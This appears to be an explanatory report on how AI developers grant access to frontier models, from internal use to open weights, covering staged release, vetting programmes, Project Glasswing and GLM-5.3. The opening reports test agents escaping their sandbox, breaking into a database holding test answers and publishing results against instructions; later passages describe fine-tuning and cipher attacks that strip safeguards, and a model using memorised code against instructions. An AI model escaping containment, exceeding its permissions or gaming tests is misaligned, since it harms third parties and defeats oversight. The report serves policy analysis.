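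In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual guardrails removed from both. Agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the test answers and much else, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. CBS News reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate after guardrails on closed models blocked some of the work.

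A day before it announced its models' role in the break-in, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, found a way to access the internet and posted the results publicly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models also gained access to real computer systems, because a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the institute ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. These models had no cyber safeguards, so the result isn't an estimate of how often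 the public versions misbehave. But it does suggest that testers can't rely on a model to stay within an exercise when nothing prevents it from leaving.

Testers switch off safeguards because a refusal would hide what the model can do. The company then has a version more dangerous than anything it sells, which needs especially strong protection against theft and escape. Transformer also warns that employees with access to such versions could use them to mount a large cyberattack. Testers can use a simulated internet, but they have to make sure it is cut off from the real one. They also lose some realism, since a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

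## Ways of giving access, from internal use to downloadable weights

An access decision has two parts: who may use the model, and what they can do with it. A company can offer the public a chat window, sell businesses an API and send the weights to a government laboratory, all for the same model. The main forms are:

- Internal use: only the developer's own staff and systems can run the model.
- Vetted-partner access: outsiders whom the developer has checked can use the model for agreed purposes, usually on the developer's servers.
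- Chat product: people use the model through the developer's website or app, with the developer's instructions, tools and filters around it.
- API access: customers' software sends requests to the model, and customers build their own products on the answers.
- Fine-tuning through an API: customers upload examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model on them, which the customers can use but not download.
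- Gated download: the developer approves each applicant and then sends a copy of the weights.
- Open weights: anyone may download the weights.
- Open source: the developer also publishes the code and information about the training data, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the model for any purpose.

Vetting determines who gets access, so a developer can combine it with most technical forms of access. For example, OpenAI vets users of GPT-Rosalind but keeps the model on its own servers, while a gated download gives vetted users the weights.

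The table shows what each form lets users do and what control it leaves the developer.

| Form | What the user can do | Observe use? | Update the model? | Limit use? | Revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Run the model, sometimes without safeguards; a few staff can alter the weights | Yes, if the company monitors its staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted partners (hosted) | Use abilities that the public version withholds | Yes | Yes | Yes, by person and purpose | Yes |
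| Chat product | Ask questions and use the tools provided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API | Automate requests and build other products | Requests and answers, but not what customers do with them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning API | Also change how the model behaves | Also the training examples | Yes, but customised versions need retraining | Yes, partly by screening the examples | Yes |
| Gated download | Run, alter and copy the model offline | No | Only by offering a new version | By contract | By contract; copies remain |
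| Open weights | The same, for anyone | No | Only by offering a new version | By licence, if at all | No |
| Open source | Also study and rework how the developer made the model | No | Only by offering a new version | No | No |

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) puts the critical boundary where the weights become public. But with a gated download, the developer gives up its technical controls earlier, as soon as the first recipient has a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan.

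Many companies call their models open source when they have published only the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not always the data itself. The difference matters a great deal to researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does, but less for misuse, which usually requires only the weights. One exception is a model trained on filtered data, because an attacker could use a detailed account of the filter to learn what was removed and train the model on it.

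### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. This is a staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and looks for harm between them. Staging worked partly because the smaller models were weaker, so early mistakes would have done less harm. It couldn't stop others from building similar models, and in August two researchers from Brown University published their own model of the same size.

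Each step of GPT-2's release was also irreversible. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers let people interact with a model without giving them a copy, so that they can use its safe abilities but can't easily reach the dangerous ones or alter the model. The developer can then give different users different permissions and change those permissions as it learns more.

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) argued against treating release as a choice between open and closed, and described six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it describes how access changes over time. A company can stage any of the other forms. By January 2025, staged release and structured access were standard advice. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI)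 and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the controls a developer should consider, along with independent audits.

### The access matrix

A company also has to decide which users get which form of access, and a gradient that ranks the forms doesn't help with that. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) use "access style" for a way of making part of a model available, and "access regime" for the full set of styles a company grants its users. They complain that companies choose their regimes ad hoc, with little evidence, and propose a matrix of four user groups and four access styles. For each combination, the company records whether there is strong evidence that access would be safe and highly beneficial, whether more research is needed, or whether the harm might outweigh the benefits.

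Here is the matrix for a hypothetical model that is very good at finding flaws in software. All the verdicts are invented.

| | Chat interface | Ordinary API | Fine-tuning API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and AI safety institutes | Allow | Allow | Allow | More research |
| Trusted auditors and partners | Allow | Allow | Allow | Withhold |
| Research community | Allow | Allow | More research | Withhold |
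| Public | Allow | More research | Withhold | Withhold |

In this example, the public gets the chat interface because tests have shown that its filters work and that it has no tools for carrying out attacks. Whether to offer the API is less clear, because an attacker could automate thousands of attempts to get past the filters. For unclear cases like this, Kembery and Reed suggest a long trial on a secure and closely monitored API. The company must check the government laboratory's security before giving it the weights.

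The company withholds the weights from researchers mainly because the cells in the last column depend on each other. Suppose it sent copies to 40 research groups, each with a 1% chance of leaking them within a year. If the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

After a leak, the public has the weights whatever the company wrote in the bottom right cell.

Kembery and Reed also warn that overly strict access may slow safety research, keep people from useful applications, and leave a few companies with most of the power over advanced AI. They want developers to commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing each style of access, partly because the style that attracts the most paying customers may also help malicious ones.

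The matrix has no row for the company's own staff, who often have the most dangerous version of the model. It also separates access by technical style, but the main programmes of 2026 gave people the same style of access with different safeguards, so a company using the matrix today would need several columns for the API alone.

### Cases near the boundary

A fine-tuning API keeps the weights on the developer's servers but lets customers change the model. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Developers can screen the examples, but Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024) evaded this screening by teaching GPT-4 a cipher. Each training example looked harmless, and the fine-tuned model followed harmful instructions written in the cipher 99% of the time. Fine-tuning still counts as hosted access because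 the developer can delete the customised model and close the account. But the developer has to test what a hostile customer could turn the model into, as it would before publishing the weights.

Meta released its later Llama models under a licence that listed forbidden uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Anyone else could download the weights after accepting the terms. These models have open weights but are not open source, because an open-source licence can't forbid particular uses or users. The licence affects large companies, which have lawyers and have assets to lose, but it does very little to stop an anonymous criminal. A risk assessment should therefore treat the model as if it had no licence.

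Many people use open-weight models only through a host, such as a cloud company. A hospital that does this has API access, and the host can filter its requests and close its account. The model is still open, because anyone the host bans can go to another host or download the weights. The host's filters and bans therefore protect the hospital's patients from careless use but don't keep the model from a determined attacker. A company that calls its open model safe because the hosted version has strong filters is describing only one of the ways people can use it.

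Closed models also reach customers through cloud companies, which can make it harder for the developer to monitor how customers use them. When Anthropic released its most capable models in June 2026, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

### Project Glasswing

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than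 40 other organisations.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

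Glasswing is also a staged release, but Anthropic first gave a strong model to a few organisations, whereas OpenAI first gave everybody a weaker version of GPT-2. Anthropic's approach suits hacking because defenders need the model's full ability to find the flaws that attackers will find. The head start is useful only if the partners repair flaws before other developers catch up, which Anthropic expected them to do within six to 12 months. Anthropic also reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. Wider access to the model helps with only part of this work.

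### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. When its filters detected a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model answered instead, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners, had the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

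This arrangement is cheaper than training separate models, and the company can move a customer from one version to the other without sending out new weights. But the public version's safety depends on its filters, because the model still has the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company has kept the arrangement for later versions.

Access has become more systematic since then. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals with a government identity document can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The second covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. Only organisations can join, with up to 75 users each, and they must provide evidence such as professional certifications or a record of published flaws. The third covers testing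 critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

### OpenAI's split access to Astra

OpenAI began by offering broader access. In April it added tiers to its own programme for security work, giving more powerful tools to users who passed stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Mythos Preview, which was available to roughly 40 organisations.

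In August OpenAI expanded a programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier gives defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that screen cyber requests, and its Red tier gives approved testers models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, 1.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the Blue version and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model had learned to refuse them. OpenAI could allow many ordinary defensive tasks by removing a filter, but it had to train a different model to give approved testers these advanced abilities.

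OpenAI became more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level of cyber ability. It released the model broadly on 3 September but initially limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) doesn't name the testers or explain how the company chose them. In November OpenAI introduced a specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

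Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches to access have become more similar. Anthropic, which started with a short list, now takes applications from individuals. OpenAI started with broad verification but now gives its strongest tools to a few users first.

### Why vet users at all?

A filter has only the text of a request and perhaps the conversation around it, and an attacker and a professional tester may write the same words. Vetting gives the company other evidence about who is asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers send 1% of the public's requests for a working exploit but 0.01% of those from vetted accounts. If the model answers 100,000 such requests, it helps attackers about 1,000 times when the requests come from the public and about ten times when they come from vetted accounts.

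Vetted users have also given their names and accepted legal terms, so they have more to lose if they misuse the model. And the company can learn how people use an ability before deciding whether to offer it more widely.

Having only a restricted public model hurts honest defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates across frontier models. Vetting can help, but not always quickly enough. Anthropic aims to decide on second-tier access within two weeks and says that high demand is causing delays. An organisation that has just discovered an intruder can't wait that long. In July, Hugging Face got round such refusals by using open-weight models.

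### Who counts as trusted

Identity documents and certificates show who people are and whether they have the relevant skills, but they are weaker evidence of what those people intend. An approved company may also employ someone dishonest or have an account stolen, and accounts that give access to models with fewer safeguards are more worth stealing. OpenAI now requires hardware security keys for individual accounts in Daybreak. Anthropic requires organisations to attest to their security controls, so it may be relying on the applicant's word for some of them. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying an article in *TIME*, wrote that the press had reported unauthorised users gaining access to Mythos.

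The checks also favour established organisations. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, told *TIME* that it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside US institutions. Anthropic offers small testing firms another route, which requires a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements seem reasonable, but a talented newcomer in a country with few certified testers would still struggle to get past the first tier.

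Even generous vetting leaves most defenders out for a while. In June 2026 Glasswing had about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The Vanguard USA reports a complaint from security researchers that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This is a good argument for admitting more defenders quickly, but a weaker one for removing the limits for everybody, unless the open models are about as capable as the restricted one.

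The companies also have commercial reasons to choose some partners over others. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cyber tools as a critical source of revenue. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic. Those two companies also run much of the world's computing infrastructure, so an independent body might well have chosen them too. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a close case.

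The public also cannot easily check a developer's decision to widen access. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of abilities like those of Mythos. About a week later it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now robust enough. The company had been working on them for months and had outside testers, so the change may have been justified, but the public had to trust Anthropic on the timing. Conor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compared such decisions in *TIME* with letting companies choose how much pollution to put in drinking water.

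On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. To ensure it complied, the company cut off every customer, including Americans. It later restored both models, with Mythos 5 returning to a set of US organisations after the government approved. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. The order worked because Anthropic still had the weights, but it also cut off defenders who had passed all the company's checks.

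## The case for and against releasing weights

Both sides of the debate over open weights can cite the shutdown of Fable 5 in June. Anthropic was able to withdraw the model, which should reassure anyone who fears that a dangerous model will spread. But the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes how the shutdown raised doubts about relying on American AI and gave Chinese developers an opportunity.

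### The argument for publishing

1. Outsiders can check a published model for faults and test its developer's claims.
2. Some research, including research on safety, requires the weights.
3. People can run the model on their own machines and keep their data private.
4. Companies that host or adapt the same model compete, which lowers prices.
5. No single company or government can take the model away.
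6. Defenders can adapt the model to protect their own systems.
7. These benefits outweigh the harm that publication adds, and safer forms of access can't provide most of them.

The first six could all be true of a model that nobody should publish, so the argument also needs premise 7.

Outside testers have found serious faults in published models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes tests that the security company CrowdStrike ran in 2025 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. When a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet, the code the model wrote was up to 50% more likely to have severe security flaws, even if the subject was irrelevant to the task. But testers can find many such faults through an API, and the weights alone don't show how the training caused them. Faults are also harder to repair once the weights are published. Tse and colleagues point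 out that the developer of a hosted model can fix it for everybody at once, while users of an open model have to install the new version themselves.

Research is a stronger argument for releasing weights. Interpretability researchers work out how a model reaches its answers by studying its internal activity, which an API doesn't normally reveal. Open weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. But much of this work could use older or weaker models, or copies that the developer gives to a few laboratories. Research is therefore a good reason to release some strong models, but hardly a reason to release every frontier model.

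With open weights, a hospital can use a model without its patients' records leaving the building, and a team can use one without a reliable internet connection. The largest models are too big for most such users to run themselves. The Wire China puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. A small clinic would have to rent the model from a host, which would mean sending its records to another company. Privacy is therefore a better argument for publishing small models than large ones, and small models usually pose less danger.

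The evidence on price is clearer. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports on a congressional investigation into why American companies use Chinese open models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. In August, 60% of the American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. People who use such a service are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model, but the figure also leaves out everyone who runs a model privately. The Manhattan Institute attributes the low prices partly to competition, since any company with servers can offer the same open model. But these companies don't have to recover the cost of training it, which falls on the developer's investors or government. If those backers lose interest, the supply of new open models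 stops.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and people who rent it to corporate serfs. The shutdown of Fable 5 somewhat supports this comparison, because nobody could have switched off an open model in the same way. But the post also notes that people who hold the weights can use a model without being able to improve on it as a frontier developer would. They still depend on the developer for the next model.

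Hugging Face needed an open model for its defence in July, when closed models refused to help its staff analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), which they ran on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute. Developers of closed models could reduce this problem with better filters or a fast way to get access in emergencies. But the defenders would still have needed a company's permission during an attack, and one of the leading closed developers had made the agents that attacked them. The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable open model, though not that they need every new one as soon as its developer finishes it.

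### The argument for holding back

1. A developer can't take back weights it has published.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. The developer can't see what people do with their copies.
4. If the model is dangerous enough, attackers will do serious harm before defenders adapt.
5. Holding back the weights keeps attackers from having a comparable model for long enough to matter.

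Published weights can't be recalled, but the same is true of a chemistry textbook, so permanence alone is weak evidence against release. How long a published model stays dangerous depends partly on what it is used for. Software makers can repair the flaws it finds, which makes it less useful to attackers, but advice on making a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

Removing safeguards from open weights takes little skill. Tse and colleagues add that users can weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary, harmless data. People also get around the safeguards on hosted models, but the company can then fix those safeguards for everyone.

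A developer that keeps its weights closed can also see how people use its model. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. If those people had been running an open model on their own computers, its developer would have seen nothing. This monitoring is a drawback for users like the hospital in the earlier example, which wants to avoid being observed. Some open models, particularly the largest, also run on hosts that could watch for misuse. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from people with substantial resources, because these models need so much computing power and expertise.

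It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain first. Defenders have to repair many flaws and then get every customer to install the update, while an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has repaired. Project Glasswing found that repairing flaws and getting updates installed takes longer than finding the flaws. But a software maker can run the model on its own code before anybody else sees it. Thinking Machines Lab finds the net effect uncertain for both hacking and biology. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers were worried that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking much cheaper, but their worry doesn't show how many attacks have occurred.

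The Astral Codex Ten post accepts most of these dangers but still opposes an early ban. It argues that governments prepare badly for disasters but react strongly after the first small one. An AI that made bioterrorism a thousand times more effective would presumably come after one that made it twice as effective, and the first few deaths would bring a ban. The median death toll of the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero, so doubling the effectiveness of such attacks wouldn't do much. The main weakness, which the post concedes, is that AI may improve so fast that nobody attempts a small attack before a large one becomes possible. Another weakness is that a ban would leave every published model in circulation, so the plan works only if the first small attack comes while those models are still fairly weak.

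### How far behind open models are

Holding back a model is pointless if attackers can soon download an equally good one. A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments put the effort into better security instead.

Researchers measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short hacking tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on long exercises. GLM-5.2 was therefore four to seven months behind. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

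The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking and matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, in general ability. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 was better still.

These estimates suggest that a developer can keep most attackers from getting a new ability for months rather than years. That is long enough to repair a web browser, but probably not to replace old equipment in a water plant. When Anthropic started Project Glasswing, it expected other developers to catch up in six to 12 months, and an open model with similar scores on some tests arrived in less than five.

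The lag isn't fixed, however, because some followers learn from the leaders' models. The Manhattan Institute cites White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If he is right, better protection against distillation might lengthen the lag and make withholding weights more useful.

### The value of waiting

Publication is permanent, so a developer has a reason to wait if it might learn something in the meantime. Take a hypothetical model, with invented values throughout. Publishing it now would bring benefits worth 10. Publishing it in six months would bring 8, because people would have gone without it for that time. If the model is dangerous, publishing it also does harm worth 100. Let p be the chance that it is dangerous, and suppose that six months of testing would certainly reveal the danger, in which case the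 company would never publish. The expected values are

- publish now: 10 − 100p;
- wait: 8 × (1 − p) = 8 − 8p.

Waiting is better when 8 − 8p is greater than 10 − 100p, which is true when p is greater than about 2.2%. If a developer is 97% sure its model is safe, p is 3%, so it should still wait.

Few tests would reveal every danger. Suppose releasing the weights is dangerous with probability p, and six months of testing would reveal a real danger with probability d. Waiting loses 2 in benefits whatever the tests find. If they reveal a danger, withholding the weights avoids a harm of 100 but gives up a benefit of 8, for a net gain of 92. So waiting is better only when 92 × p × d is greater than 2. If testing would reveal a quarter of dangers, p has to be above 8.7%.

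If testing would reveal only a tenth, p would have to be above 22%. But publishing now does more harm than good on average once p passes 10%, and waiting for such weak tests doesn't make publishing worthwhile. The company should therefore publish at once if p is below 10% and not publish at all if it is above. A delay that teaches the company nothing and protects nobody only postpones the harm, though people sometimes treat delay as the cautious middle course.

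A delay can still protect people even if it reveals nothing. If defenders used the six months to repair their systems and so cut the harm from 100 to 60, releasing now would be worth 10 − 100p and waiting would be worth 8 − 60p. Waiting would then be better if p were above 5%.

A rival may also publish first. Suppose there is a chance r that it publishes an equally dangerous model within the six months, and that a second such model would add no further harm. If the developer's model is dangerous, waiting then saves only 92 − 100r on average, so p has to be above 2 ÷ (92 − 100r) for waiting to be the better choice.

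| What happens during the six months (invented values) | Waiting beats publishing now when the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| Testing reveals any danger | 2.2% |
| Testing reveals a quarter of dangers | 8.7% |
| Testing reveals nothing, but repairs cut the harm to 60 | 5% |
| Testing reveals any danger, but a rival has a 50% chance of publishing first | 4.8% |
| The same, with an 80% chance | 17% |
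| The same, with a chance of 92% or more | Never |

A company that wants to release its model's weights will find it easy to believe that a rival is about to do the same. If it waits and the rival does release a comparable model, it can see what people do with that model before deciding about its own.

Thinking Machines Lab recommends releasing a model in stages, for instance through a monitored API and then hosted fine-tuning, with the company always choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. A staged release loses less than doing nothing for six months, because people can use the model and defenders can prepare in the meantime. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe enough once defences have improved.

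### The July letter

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks" but, according to CBS News, argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. A post on Astral Codex Ten gives a higher number of signatories and also lists OpenAI, Amazon and Meta among them.

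Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent those chips out. This financial interest doesn't refute their argument about defence, which the experience of Hugging Face supports. But the companies were mainly arguing against a ban, and it is easier to show that a ban would be a mistake than to show that any particular model should be published.

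Anthropic didn't sign. A few days later, Dario Amodei published a reply disputing the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought they were at least as likely to make the work harder. Anthropic said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". The Astral Codex Ten post called this ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Anthropic hadn't said what should happen then.

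### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and made it available through its API and coding products, but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed more tests and stronger controls. In the meantime, KrASIA reports, only selected partners and verified users would get its most sensitive security functions.

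Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that hacking ability developed faster than it expected. Only the speed can have surprised the company, because it had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by giving it practice tasks. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further post-training. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, Z.ai's score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months. Testing GLM-5.2 in June would not have shown how dangerous a little more training could make it, and by then its weights were public. A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives everyone else a starting point for a stronger model, although few have Z.ai's expertise and computing power.

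Z.ai described three protections: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. The first two work only if whoever hosts the model chooses to keep them. The company then published the weights under the MIT licence, which puts almost no limits on use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

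*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, called this the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI wrote a framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, so it isn't a disinterested judge, but the step does seem to have been new.

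Even a two-week delay can be worthwhile, because little is lost by waiting. If a six-month delay counts as a loss of 2 on the invented scale above, two weeks counts as about 0.15, and waiting would be worthwhile at a 1.7% chance of danger even if the tests revealed only one danger in ten. But tests are useful only if a bad result would make the company delay release further, and Z.ai announced roughly when it would publish before it had finished testing.

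Two weeks was much too short for repairs. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's claim that it had worked with security teams in China to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Only 53 were public at the time of the announcement, and Z.ai was keeping most of the rest secret while it notified the projects. This is real defensive work, but it took place before the weights were public, so it supports giving defenders early access more than it supports publishing the weights.

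CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, after the weights were released. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of tests. Kumari (2026) notes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the American models in this comparison included some available only to vetted users.

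Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model can build complete attacks without human guidance, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. In one experiment described by Kumari, a researcher spent 20 minutes on instructions. A smaller version of the model then worked for eight hours, at a cost of $20.40, to combine two known flaws into a working exploit. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

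In October the security company Irregular published another set of results, which Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) summarises. The table gives the main figures.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: overall score for turning flaws into attacks | Z.ai | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
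| ExploitBench: complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% of 100 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview: 6%; Kimi K3: none |
| Attacks in several stages on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | Irregular's best result for an open model |

In the two ExploitBench rows, the overall score can be much higher than the share of complete exploits because the benchmark also counts several milestones on the way to one. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests are small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai's comparison with the newer Mythos 5 shows a clear gap in building attacks, though Baptista and Chen reported in August that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's scores.

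Irregular's tests also suggest that memorisation may have inflated some of these results. When it tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Recognising the original code makes the planted flaws easier to find. In other tests, the model kept using memorised code after explicit instructions not to. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so their scores may be inflated too.

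Each party has something to gain. Z.ai is a listed company whose shares had risen more than 2,000% between January and late June. A warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it, although Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper ones, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing. The magazine also finds the weak safeguards unsurprising in an open model, and stresses that running one with 320 billion weights takes a lot of computing power. That is a real obstacle for an amateur, but a much smaller one for a criminal group that can rent the hardware.

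These interests matter less for the measurements than for what should follow, because all three parties agree that GLM-5.3 is very good at hacking. Fasano and colleagues judge that the weak safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious users can do, but acknowledge that defenders benefit too. None of the tests measured how many attackers or defenders have used the model. Z.ai could have sold access through its API and withheld the weights for a few months while its partners worked through the 2,436 flaws. Open-weight users would have had to wait, but the projects would have had a much better chance to make repairs, so a delay looks like the better choice unless a rival was very likely to publish something similar first.

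OpenAI signed the July letter, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open models whose hacking skills are at or near the frontier. A company can consistently oppose a ban and still think that some models should stay closed.

### Policy in China and the United States

Chinese leaders have encouraged open models, with some reservations. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but warned in the same speech about the pace of AI. The Wire China argues that openness has suited both Beijing and Chinese companies so far, but that limits may now be necessary. According to Tse and colleagues, a national standards body, TC260, has recommended that developers and open-source communities strengthen their rules on disclosing risks,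 forbidden uses and security duties. TC260's framework advises developers to set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones.

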